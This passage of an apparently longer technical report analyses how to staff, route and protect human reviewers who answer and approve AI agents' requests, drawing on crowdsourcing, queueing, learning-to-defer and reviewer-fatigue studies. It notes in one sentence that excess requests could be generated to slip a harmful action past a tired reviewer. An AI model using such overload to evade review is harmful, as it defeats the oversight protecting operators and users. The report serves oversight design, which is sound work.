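Suppose Ana, Ben and a new colleague, Carla, answer three questions. Ana and Ben agree on all three, and Carla disagrees with them on two. In a simplified first round, Ana and Ben each get a trust score of 2 and Carla gets −2, so her answers now count as evidence for the opposite answer. Three questions are far too few to conclude this, and Carla may have been right both times she disagreed.

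The number of answers needed per question depends on the quality of the crowd, q, which is the average of (2p − 1)² for workers who are right with probability p. Someone who always answers correctly contributes 1 and someone who guesses at random contributes 0. Karger and colleagues proved that their method needs a number of answers proportional to 1/q, and that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Majority voting needs a number proportional to 1/q², so halving q makes it need about four times as many answers, compared with about twice as many for their method.

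In a test on Mechanical Turk, 28 people compared colors in 50 questions. The method began to beat majority voting at around eight answers per question. With too few answers per question or per worker, extra rounds can make the results worse, so majority voting is the better choice.

Human overseers don't have time to give each request anywhere near eight answers. If the pool asked for a second opinion on 10% of requests in the normal hour, the average wait would rise from 3.3 to 7.2 minutes. At 25%, the queue would grow without limit. Second opinions are therefore practical mainly for high-stakes requests.

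They also help much more when they come from more accurate people. If three people as good at billing as Ana answered a yes-or-no question independently, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time. It would take about 65 people like Ben to reach 95%. If votes were weighted correctly for accuracy, six people like Ben would have to agree to overrule Ana.

Karger and colleagues also proved that adapting assignments to earlier answers gains little in the worst case if workers never return, because information about a worker is useless once that worker has left. They conclude that adaptive assignment needs a good reputation system to be beneficial. A permanent team can benefit much more, since a record of Ana's answers this week still helps to route requests next week.

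### Finding an expert: Aardvark

The Aardvark service sent each person's question to someone in their extended social network who was likely to know the answer. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Social Search Engine*, Horowitz and Kamvar (2010) explain how it chose whom to ask. It estimated the question's topics, then scored each candidate by multiplying how well their knowledge fitted those topics by how well they suited the person asking.

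Suppose the software estimates that a question is 70% about restaurants and 30% about dating. A candidate who scores 0.6 on restaurants and 0.2 on dating has a topic score of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. If the candidate's score for suiting the asker is 0.5, the final score is 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24.

Aardvark identified its users' expertise without testing them. New users named at least three topics they knew about, and friends could add others. Software also looked for topics in people's profiles, blogs and status updates. Aardvark then learned from when someone muted a topic, declined a question or received bad feedback on an answer.

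The system didn't always send a question to the best-qualified person. It favored people who were online, usually active at that time of day and not recently contacted, and it normally approached each person less than once a day. It asked candidates one by one or a few at a time until somebody gave a satisfactory answer. In three examples that Horowitz and Kamvar describe, it contacted 17 people and got six answers.

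By October 2009, Aardvark had 90,361 users, who had asked 225,047 questions and given 386,702 answers. Horowitz and Kamvar report that the vast majority of questions got prompt and satisfactory answers. But about 65% of a sample of questions were at least partly matters of opinion, such as where to find a good deli. The asker's satisfaction is a good measure of a restaurant tip, but an AI agent that asks about a firewall setting may accept a wrong answer and carry on.

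Declined requests would also be useful to a help desk if it recorded why people declined them. Aardvark let people reply "pass" or "busy", and only "pass" gives much indication of what they know.

### Paying people to stand by

Finding the right person is of little use if that person takes an hour to respond. Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011) therefore paid crowd workers a small wage to stay on call, and could gather a group of them in two seconds. The workers could do other tasks until an alert called them.

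In *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing*, Bernstein, Karger and colleagues (2012) used queueing theory to decide how many people to keep waiting. Each new task takes one person out of the standby pool, and the system starts recruiting a replacement. An empty place in the pool therefore behaves like a busy telephone line, and a task that finds all c places empty is like a caller who gets a busy signal. Erlang's loss formula gives the probability of this:

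(ρᶜ/c!) ÷ (1 + ρ + ρ²/2! + … + ρᶜ/c!)

Here ρ is the number of tasks that arrive in the time it takes to recruit one replacement. If ρ is 0.5, a pool of two people is empty when 7.7% of tasks arrive, and a pool of three is empty when 1.3% arrive. A manager who wants fewer than 5% of tasks to wait therefore needs three people. On average, 2.5 of them are waiting for a task, so at half a cent a minute each, keeping them available costs about 1.25 cents a minute.

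The same formula can show how many experts to keep on standby for urgent help requests. In the busy hour, 4.8 urgent requests arrive and each takes six minutes, so ρ is 0.48. Suppose urgent requests go to the ordinary pool when no expert is free.

| Experts on standby | Urgent requests that find nobody free | Experts idle on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 7% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1% | 2.5 |

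Keeping a crowd worker on standby costs 30 cents an hour, compared with $120 for a specialist. A second specialist on standby adds about $105 an hour in idle time and lets 1.2 more urgent requests an hour start immediately. This pays off only if an immediate start is worth at least $87 per request. The threshold is lower if the specialist can do other useful work while waiting.

The formula holds for any distribution of recruitment times, but it requires tasks to arrive independently, although Bernstein and colleagues state that it needs no assumptions about how tasks arrive. If ten agents get stuck at the same time, they will immediately empty a pool of three.

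In the earlier experiments, 10–20% of the workers on standby never responded to the alert. The suggested remedy is to alert someone else after a short time. If each person has a 15% chance of not responding, independently of the others, the chance that two in a row don't respond is about 2%.

### Learning to defer to several experts

Deferral means an automated system hands a case to a human instead of deciding it. The simplest systems defer whenever the software's confidence is low. That can waste people's time, because cases that are hard for the software may be hard for them too. "Learning to defer" instead involves estimating how likely the human is to be right, and handing over the case only if the human is likely to do better than the software. With several experts, the system sends the case to the one most likely to be right, or decides it itself if the software is more likely to be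 right than any of them.

If one expert is better than everyone else at everything, this rule sends every case to that person. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, address this problem with a system called DeCCaF, designed for fraud review. It has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
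2. An expertise model estimates the probability that each expert would judge the case correctly. One model covers the whole team and takes the expert's identity as an input, so what it learns about one expert can improve its estimates for the others.
3. A solver takes a batch of cases and finds the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions, given how many cases each expert can handle that day.

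Earlier methods were designed for training data in which every expert had judged every case, which companies rarely have. DeCCaF needs only one expert's judgment per case. The manager can also change the experts' capacities from day to day, for example when someone is on leave, without retraining the models.

The system gives costlier mistakes more weight in training. In the main fraud scenario, rejecting an honest customer's bank account application costs 5.7% as much as accepting a fraudulent one.

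Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications based on real ones, with nine simulated fraud analysts. Each analyst handled about a tenth of the cases, as did the classifier. The table shows the average penalty for mistakes per 100 cases, counting a missed fraud as 1. The "greedy" method gives each case to the expert with the highest estimated accuracy among those who can still take cases.

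| Honest applications flagged for review | Cost of a false alarm | Random assignment | Greedy | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF reduced costs by 8.4% on average. It was clearly better than the greedy method in five of the six scenarios, but in the first row it was no better than random assignment. In the two scenarios with the lowest false-alarm costs, the expertise model ranked the experts' chances of being right no better than chance. The 15% reduction in the fourth row therefore probably came from choosing which cases to leave to the classifier rather than from matching cases to experts.

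The simulated analysts made mistakes according to a fixed formula, so their behavior was probably easier to learn than that of real people. The training data also came from a period when each case went to a randomly chosen analyst, and a help desk that has always routed requests by skill has no such data. The model learned from about 2,900 judgments per analyst. In the running example, a responder would need about nine weeks to answer that many requests, and someone would have to check whether each answer was right.

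Another difference is that fraud analysts can receive a day's cases in one batch, while a blocked agent needs an answer soon. In the busy hour, about 22 requests are waiting at any moment, so the solver has plenty to choose from. In the normal hour, only about two are waiting, so the pool would gain little from a solver unless it held requests back.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses DeCCaF's approach to costs and capacity to decide which of an AI agent's actions need human approval. It also takes from another system, FALCON, the idea that experts become less accurate as they tire. Turan's software doesn't choose between reviewers with different skills, so it doesn't show how well DeCCaF's matching would work for agents' requests.

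### When experts disagree

All these methods need some standard for a correct answer. Fraud is usually discovered eventually, but people may continue to disagree about whether an agent's action was too risky to approve. Turan instructed a language model to simulate three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, and had each label 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that, since the personas were written to differ.

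When a question has no correct answer, a record of who was right mostly shows who agreed with whoever keeps it. Comparing responders' answers with each other doesn't solve this. Karger and colleagues suggest defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say, which suits questions about colors. But if four of five responders share a misunderstanding about database permissions, the algorithm will rate the fifth as less reliable, even though only the fifth is correct. For decisions about acceptable risk, a manager would do better to set a policy and name someone with the authority to apply it.

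### Sparse and misleading feedback

If the pool checks 5% of its answers, it checks 16 a day, or 1.6 for each of the ten combinations of five responders and two subjects. Collecting 60 checked answers for each combination would take almost eight weeks, and by then the agents' questions may have changed.

The answers that do get checked can also mislead. Suppose Ana is right on 98% of easy security questions and 80% of hard ones, while Ben is right on 95% and 50%. If Ana gets all the hard questions and Ben all the easy ones, she will score 80% and he will score 95%. Software that ignored difficulty would then send the hard questions to Ben. Alves and colleagues warn that such records could also make performance reviews unfair, and suggest regularly giving each expert some randomly chosen cases. Results on those cases could be used to compare people on the same mix of work and to detect changes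 in someone's skills.

Feedback is also missing for requests that never reach a human. Lykouris and Weng (2024) study software that decides which social media posts need human review in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. The software learns only from the posts people review, and it gets those results late when the review queue is long. Their method therefore has reviewers first take the posts the software would learn most from. To limit the delay for other posts, it allows only one such post to wait at a time. A help desk could use the same limit for requests it assigns in order to learn about its responders.

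### Newcomers who never get hard cases

Most of these models treat skill as fixed, but people improve with practice. If the best assignment today always sends billing questions to Ana, it can stop Ben from ever becoming good at them. A newcomer like Carla is worse off because, with no record, she may get only the simplest requests, which show little about what she could do.

Suppose Ben's accuracy in billing would rise steadily from 60% to 80% over his first 100 billing questions. If he takes them while Ana handles security, he is right 70% of the time on average, and the pool gets 1.65 correct answers per pair of questions instead of 1.70, or five fewer over the 100 pairs. Afterwards it gets 0.95 + 0.80 = 1.75 per pair, so it makes up the loss over the next 100 pairs and gains from then on. It also has a second person for billing questions when Ana is away.

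Real people may learn more slowly, and some won't improve without feedback. A pool could start newcomers on low-stakes requests of every kind, then give them a small, fixed share of harder ones, with an experienced colleague checking their answers before the agent acts. The checks take the colleague's time, so this is better done in the normal hour than the busy one.

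## How a long queue changes the quality of answers

Most of the calculations so far assume that a responder works at the same speed and with the same care however long the queue is. Hospital studies suggest that people under pressure speed up at first, then slow down and make more mistakes. If responders to AI agents do the same, a staffing plan based only on waiting times won't account for all the harm from a long queue.

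### Speeding up, then tiring

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied two jobs at a large US teaching hospital, the simpler of which was moving patients around the building. In a sample of 17,000 trips averaging 13 minutes, trips took about 3% less time when the share of transporters who were busy rose by 20%. But after four hours with that share ten percentage points above the shift's average, trips took about 0.9% longer.

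The other job was heart and chest surgery, where 2,740 patients stayed an average of 13 days. Stays were about 20% shorter when the unit was 10% fuller, but they were 2% longer for each percentage point that the unit's load had been above usual over the previous week. By these estimates, a week at 10% above the usual load would cancel nearly all the time saved.

Overwork was also associated with more deaths. After a week at ten percentage points above the usual load, the risk of dying in hospital was 2.2 percentage points higher, an increase of about a third over the average of 6.8%. The load at the time had no significant effect on this risk, so the danger seems to come from sustained pressure rather than a busy day. The study adjusted for 19 medical risk factors, but busy weeks may still have brought sicker patients.

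People can only speed up so much, even before they tire. *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a study of 203 California hospitals, found that patients' stays lengthened as hospitals filled up, then shortened as staff discharged patients early to free beds, then lengthened again above 93% occupancy.

Answering help requests is more like paperwork than surgery, and paperwork also gets worse when people are busy. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012) found that busier doctors in a trauma department recorded fewer patients as "high-severity", even after adjusting for the patients' characteristics and condition. That status raised the hospital's payment by 47.8% on average. People waiting in a queue would not notice this lapse, because the doctor still completes the form.

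### Reviewers of AI-written code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. They divided each person's reviews into ten equal stages, from first to last.

| | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
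| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers had more work waiting and inspected each change less closely.

Approvals of agent-written changes may have risen because the agents improved, since all the main ones received updates during the study. However, Yu and colleagues found that approvals rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the calendar date, which is evidence against this explanation. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, so they could not tell whether reviewers were approving more bad changes.

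The drop in comments does not necessarily mean that reviewers read less carefully. Reviewers have less to complain about in changes they approve, so more approvals alone would bring fewer comments. Changes that waited longer for a review were also not significantly more likely to be approved. The study therefore shows that reviewers' behavior changed with experience, but not that a long queue was the cause.

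### When faster tasks make a longer queue

A responder's work also changes if the agent drafts an answer and the responder only has to check it. Most checks are quick, but some wrong drafts pass and have to be repaired later. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model the effect on a single team that handles one task at a time.

In their example, a person needs an hour on average to do a task without AI, and the times vary little. With an AI draft, checking always takes half an hour. In 15% of cases an error escapes and causes further work, about 2.3 hours on average. The average time per task falls to

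0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 0.85 hours

However, the squared coefficient of variation, the measure of unevenness in the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, rises from 0.10 to 1.25. That formula gives these average waits:

| Tasks per hour | Wait without AI | Wait with AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 0.9 | 4 hours 57 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

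At moderate loads, the occasional long repair delays every task behind it, so waits get longer even though the average task is shorter. If the team was more than about 76% utilized without AI, the time saved matters more because the team was running out of capacity.

The harm in this example is small, because AI drafts never add more than about a minute to the total of waiting and task time. It also depends on manual times being very regular. If they varied as much as the exponential distribution in the running example, the same drafts would shorten waits at every load. Requests that range from passwords to design reviews already take very different amounts of time, so a tail of repairs would probably do less harm there than in Bartolucci and Vivo's example, though a longer tail could still do a lot.

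Repairs matter more when a team is overloaded. Drafts reduce the team's workload only if checking them, plus the expected repairs, takes less time than doing the task by hand. In the example, this stops being true once checkers miss an error in more than about 21% of drafts. A manager who counts only the checking time would overlook this, especially if another department does the repairs.

### Why a busy reviewer checks less

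Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a reviewer may have good reason to check less when the queue is long. Each minute of checking reduces the chance of a costly error but delays everyone who is waiting. The reviewer should therefore check a draft only if its chance of being wrong exceeds

cost of a minute of the reviewer's time ÷ (rate at which checking removes risk × cost of an error)

Spending longer on one request also delays others. In the running example, Erlang C implies that one extra minute on a request adds about 4.3 minutes to the other requests' total wait in a normal hour and about two hours in a sustained busy hour.

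Suppose a minute of waiting costs $1, a wrong approval costs $2,000, and checking removes the remaining risk at a rate of 20% a minute. In the normal hour, a draft is worth checking if its chance of being wrong is above 4.3 ÷ (0.2 × 2,000), or about 1%. At the busy hour's cost of delay, the threshold is about 31%. Checking less also shortens the queue, which lowers that cost, so the threshold would settle between 1% and 31%.

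The threshold can also rise because the drafts get worse. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common without changing the number of tasks, the threshold rose from 11% to 33%. Reviewers spent more time on the risky drafts, which lengthened the queue and left less time for the others. Busy periods often bring harder cases as well, so reviewers may scrutinize each draft least when errors are most frequent.

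This doesn't justify approving everything quickly in the busy hour, because the threshold for a wrong approval that costs $200,000 is still only 0.3% at that hour's cost of delay. A manager could therefore let responders skip checks on reversible actions where a mistake would cost little, but require a full check where a mistake would be expensive, however long the queue is. The formula also assumes a fixed number of responders. When it implies ignoring a 30% risk of a $2,000 mistake, another responder would probably be worth the salary.

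### Why reviewing everything may not be safest

Turan simulated how well a human reviewer who tires would check the 125 actions by coding agents described earlier. Software gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to the reviewer. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, which Turan calls capacity. Each further review lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

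| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest share of actions for the software to send to the reviewer was 64–72%. Sending too few lets dangerous actions go ahead without review, and sending too many means the reviewer is tired when some of the dangerous ones arrive. Someone could also create excess requests on purpose to get a harmful one past a tired reviewer.

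No human reviewers took part, and Turan assumed the curve for how reviewers tire rather than measuring it. One author labeled which actions were dangerous. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed curve.

The figure of 64–72% would also be a poor guide for a real pool. Two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's labels because he chose difficult cases. Where nearly all actions are harmless, the best share to review would probably be much lower.

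Adding reviewers would also change the conclusion. If five people split the 125 actions evenly, and each could review 25 before tiring, they would catch every dangerous action in this model. Real people miss things even when fresh, but the calculation shows that the limit comes from the load on each person. At eight requests an hour, each responder in the running example would reach 25 reviews after about three hours.

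### Building fatigue into deferral

Turan took the idea of a tiring expert from FALCON, a system that decides case by case whether a human or the software should answer. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained it by trial and error on long sequences of images. Before each decision, FALCON receives the image and the number of cases the human has already handled. It earns a reward for each correct final answer, whether it came from the human or the software.

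Each case sent to the human affects how well they do on later ones. FALCON can therefore learn not to send an easy image to a fresh expert, saving the expert's attention for a harder one. Zhang and colleagues also set upper and lower limits on the human's share of the work. During training, a penalty grows whenever the share is outside those limits.

The simulated humans' accuracy rises over the first few cases, then falls slowly, then faster, and finally levels off. For example, it might start at 90%, reach 100% and end at 70%. Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON with three patterns of fatigue that it had not been specifically trained on. The table shows accuracy averaged over all possible divisions of the work between human and software.

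| Human accuracy over the session | FALCON | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Falls gradually | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Falls quickly | 71.7% | 67.5% |

The other methods treat a person's accuracy as constant, so FALCON had an obvious advantage in a test where accuracy fell. The size of its lead depends on how closely the simulated fatigue resembles real fatigue.

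Zhang and colleagues based one curve on the performance of real radiologists in a 1997 study of mammogram reading. Over 100 consecutive readings, the radiologists' rate of correctly recalling patients for further tests fell from 78% to 66%, so they missed about 50% more patients. FALCON still did better than the other methods when simulated experts followed that curve, although the test used images of colon tissue rather than mammograms.

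Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested FALCON only with simulated humans, and that it treats every case as equally tiring. It also allows no recovery during a session, though a quiet half hour may refresh a responder. A pool could use the basic idea without the trained system by giving difficult requests to the qualified responder with the lightest recent load.

### Limits on load and cases with known answers

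A simpler protection is to limit how much each person reviews. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a separate limit for each level of risk and each period of time. For example, the limit might be 20 requests an hour for small purchases and four an hour for database changes. The paper also suggests leaving some decisions entirely to humans, so that they stay engaged and keep the skills they need to judge the agents' work.

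Before choosing the limit, a manager has to find out where responders' attention starts to fail. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work gets more complex. These signs are ambiguous because an experienced responder may be faster for good reasons.

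Cases with known answers give more direct evidence. The manager plants requests that contain a known error and counts how many the responders catch. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed case could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends also using old cases whose correct answers were established without time pressure, and comparing those answers with reviewers' decisions under a normal workload.

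To tell a 90% catch rate from a 70% one, the manager needs roughly 60 planted cases in quiet hours and another 60 in busy ones. Adding one planted case an hour lengthens the average wait from 3.3 to 4 minutes in the normal hour, but would lengthen it from 27 to 57 minutes in a sustained busy hour, because the pool has room for only two more requests. To test under heavy load, the manager would need an extra responder, with the others still handling as many requests as usual. The agent's action must also stay on hold, so that a mistaken approval of a planted request does no damage.

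Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge people's performance. Responders who know that managers measure review time can leave a request open while they do something else. They would have less reason to do so if managers used the results to set workloads rather than to rank people.

### Fewer requests or more unseen errors

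Sending fewer requests can protect responders' attention, but then nobody reviews the actions that agents no longer ask about. Even a tired responder would catch some of the errors in those actions. Fewer requests make the work safer only if responders catch enough additional errors in the remaining requests to outweigh the ones that go unreviewed.

Suppose 30 of the 40 requests in a normal hour come from a risky group, in which 10% contain a serious error, and the other ten come from a safer group, in which 1% do. If responders review everything and catch 80% of the errors, they miss 0.62 errors an hour. If they let the ten safer requests go ahead without review, they miss 0.1 errors an hour in that group, so the total falls only if they catch more than 82.7% of the errors in the risky group. That seems achievable with a quarter fewer requests to review. But if 5% of the supposedly safer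 requests contained an error, responders would have to catch more than 93.3% of the errors in the risky group, which is much less likely.

To set the balance, the manager has to measure how the catch rate changes with each responder's load and how often actions that skip review are wrong. If some errors do much more harm than others, the manager should weight errors by harm. The manager can use planted cases to measure the catch rate. Someone has to check a random sample of the skipped actions afterwards, because the agents' own reports may leave out errors they didn't notice.

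If responders check 300 randomly chosen actions and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. At six minutes each, the checks take 30 hours, but responders can do them in quiet hours because no agent is waiting for the result.

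## Agents that take the queue into account before asking

An agent deciding whether to ask a human usually weighs the value of the answer against its own delay, but leaves out the delay to other agents, whose questions have to wait while the human answers this one. Economists call this kind of effect on others an externality.

In the running example, an agent that asks in a normal hour gets its answer after a little over nine minutes. Erlang C implies that its request also adds about 23 minutes to the combined wait of other requests. In a sustained busy hour, an extra request adds about 12 hours, spread over all the requests that arrive before the pool next catches up.

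Suppose a blocked agent could find its answer by searching old orders for 15 minutes, while a human would answer in nine. If only its own task counted, it should ask. But if all the waiting agents are blocked too, asking uses about 32 minutes of the group's time in a normal hour, so the agent should search. A rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" ignores the queue, so it gives the same result in the normal and busy hours even though asking in the busy hour does about 30 times as much harm to the other agents.

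### Searching, working or asking

Wang and colleagues model a batch of tasks that share one human. Each task has its own agent, which lacks one fact. In each period the agent can search existing records or do a unit of work that doesn't depend on the fact, but not both. The human is available in each period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question. An agent can keep searching after it asks, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. A central controller makes all the decisions and tries to minimize the total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

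Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact. If p is the initial chance that they do, and α is the chance that one search finds a fact that is there, the next search after k failures succeeds with probability

pα(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the fifth 4%.

Suppose an agent has asked its question, has no other work and finds the human unavailable. Another search is worthwhile if

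chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of the expected wait) > cost of a search

If an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, and the human is available half the time, the part in brackets is 1 + 2 = 3. At a search cost of 0.1, the agent should give up after five failed searches. When it should ask depends on the cost of interrupting the human. At 1.5 or less, it should ask at once and search while it waits. At 3 it should ask after one failed search, and at 8 after three.

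### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

Other work might seem to make a question less urgent. Wang and colleagues proved that it can instead be a reason to ask earlier. In their example, the records contain the fact with a probability of 50%, and one search settles whether they do. The human is available half the time. A search costs 0.1, while a period of delay, an interruption and an answer cost 1 each. The expected total costs are:

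| | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first, since a successful search avoids bothering the human. An agent with other work should ask at once, because searching would delay that work, whereas the agent can continue it while the human answers. If the human is unavailable, the agent searches in the meantime and withdraws the question if the search succeeds. Asking first raises the chance that the human has to answer from 50% to 75%.

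Asking early is better here only because the agent can withdraw the question. If the agent had to stop searching once it asked, the cost would be 4.00 for asking at once and 3.60 for searching first. Being able to withdraw lowers the cost by only 0.05 in this example. In wider tests where agents could search repeatedly, it lowered the cost in every setting, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average, but it also increased the number of questions the human answered in 19% to 40% of the settings.

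Counting questions is therefore a poor way to judge agents. Anthropic reported a fall in interventions per session. Its agents may be making better use of people's time, but interventions would also fall if the agents searched for too long before asking.

### A third task can reverse the order of two others

The c-mu rule gives each request a score that depends only on that request. Wang and colleagues use a three-task example to show that no such score always gives the best order when agents can also search. In the example, the human is available in every period, none of the agents has other work, and each needs at most one search.

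| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

A search costs 0.01, and asking and answering a question cost 0.10 together. Suppose first that only A and B are waiting. If the human answers A while B searches, the first period costs 5 for delay and 0.11 for the question and the search. B's search fails 90% of the time, and answering B then costs another 1.10:

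A first: 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10

B first: 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10 = 6.135

A should go first, by a small margin. With C also waiting, the first period costs 0.5 more. If the human starts with A, B's search will probably fail and leave two questions, which cost 2.20 to resolve. If the human starts with B, A's search will probably succeed and leave only C's question, which costs 0.60:

A first: 5.61 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 2.20 = 7.65

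B first: 5.61 + 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 5.20 = 7.36

Starting with C would cost 7.86, so B should now go first. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score that put A ahead of B in the first case would wrongly do the same in the second.

Such reversals seem rare. Wang and colleagues generated 4,000 random sets of three tasks and kept the 3,942 that had a clear order between the first two. Adding the third task reversed that order in 2.0% of them and changed which question the human should answer first in 0.8%.

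### The pairwise price of attention

Software can find the best plan for three tasks by comparing all the possibilities, but their number grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy solves only small problems exactly: each task with a human to itself, and each pair of tasks sharing one. The difference is the pair's price of attention:

price = cost of the pair sharing a human − cost of each task with its own human

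A alone costs 4.10 and B alone costs 1.10, but together they cost 6.10, so their price is the extra 0.90. When both agents are blocked and only the human can help, the price is the lower of their two delay costs multiplied by the average time until the human is next available. For delay costs of 4 and 1 and a human who is available half the time, the price is 1 × 2 = 2, because the task with the lower delay cost waits two more periods on average.

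The policy estimates the cost of any situation by adding the single-task costs and the prices of all the pairs. In each period, it chooses the decision with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. In the three-task example, it correctly starts with B. Without the prices, it would estimate 7.20 for starting with A and 7.235 for starting with B, so it would choose A.

Prices for pairs of agents can miss a bottleneck that arises only in a larger group. Suppose 12 agents each have nine periods of other work and share a human who is always available. The human could easily answer any two of them in time, so every price is zero at first, and asking later looks as good as asking now. A version of the policy that waits when options tie postpones its questions until the human can no longer keep up, and its cost is 163 instead of 114. The standard version asks when options tie, which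 is optimal here.

Wang and colleagues proved that the policy is optimal when at most two questions remain, and that it is within a factor of two of optimal when searching can no longer help. They have no comparable guarantee for larger groups that can still search.

### How much coordination saves

Wang and colleagues compared the policy with the exact optimum in 864 simulated cases of three or four tasks.

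| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Saving from using the Pairwise Coordination Policy instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | – |
| The same without prices | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, costliest delay first | 31% | 18% |
| Search once, then ask | 43% | 29% |
| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 31% |

The savings of 18% to 31% come mostly from choosing sensibly between searching and asking for each task. The prices themselves save only 1.1% on average. Their average saving grew with group size, from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Someone who runs four agents could probably do without the prices.

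The prices work mainly by making agents search more. An agent that considers only its own task ignores that a successful search also frees the human for other tasks. With four tasks, no other work and expensive searches, the version without prices made 1.5 searches per case on average, while the optimal policy made 2.7.

In a case study, language-model agents did the work themselves. From four suppliers, each agent had to choose the cheapest one that could deliver in time, but it did not know the latest acceptable delivery date. A search returned six documents, including outdated versions, drafts and requirements for other purchases. The binding requirement was among them only if the search succeeded. A script simulated the human. The table shows average costs per group of four tasks, with ten groups per row.

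| Human available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Without prices | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The prices made a clear difference only when the human's time was scarce and searching was expensive, where they saved 11.2% on average. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only ten groups, though the mathematical model predicts a similar 9.4%.

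The agents correctly recognized all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 document packets that lacked the requirement. The study therefore shows that the coordination works when agents can tell whether they have found the answer. Real company records may be much harder to interpret.

### Scores for operators who assist many robots

Robotics researchers had already studied how a few people should divide their attention among many machines. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) consider a fleet of delivery robots that travel through a series of points and sometimes get stuck. An operator can free a stuck robot or steer a working one past a difficult point. This is a "restless bandit", a scheduling problem in which the state of each task can change even while nobody is working on it.

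The method gives each robot a score called the Whittle index. The index is the hypothetical fee per step of an operator's time at which getting help and going without would be equally good for the robot. Operators go to the robots with the highest indexes.

Suppose a stuck robot loses $1 per step and needs no more help once it is free. If an operator has a 50% chance of freeing it in each step, and future costs count 10% less with every step, help is worth up to $4.50 per step. If a second robot loses $2 per step but the operator has only a 20% chance of freeing it, help is worth up to $3.60 per step, so the first robot gets the operator. In this simple case, the index (the most that help is worth per step) is proportional to the cost of delay times the rate of finishing, so it ranks the robots in the same order as the c-mu rule.

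The index makes sense only if a robot that should go without help in a given situation should still go without it when the fee rises. Dahiya and colleagues derived conditions that let software check this separately for each state of each robot, so the amount of calculation grows only in proportion to the number of robots. The method also works for any number of operators, whereas Wang and colleagues' model has only one.

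In simulations, the index came close to the optimum and beat methods that looked one or two steps ahead. Dahiya and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the best allocation, and the three-task example shows how this kind of score can fail. A help desk with many agents and several responders might still reasonably accept occasional errors for a simpler calculation.

### When to defer a case to a busy expert

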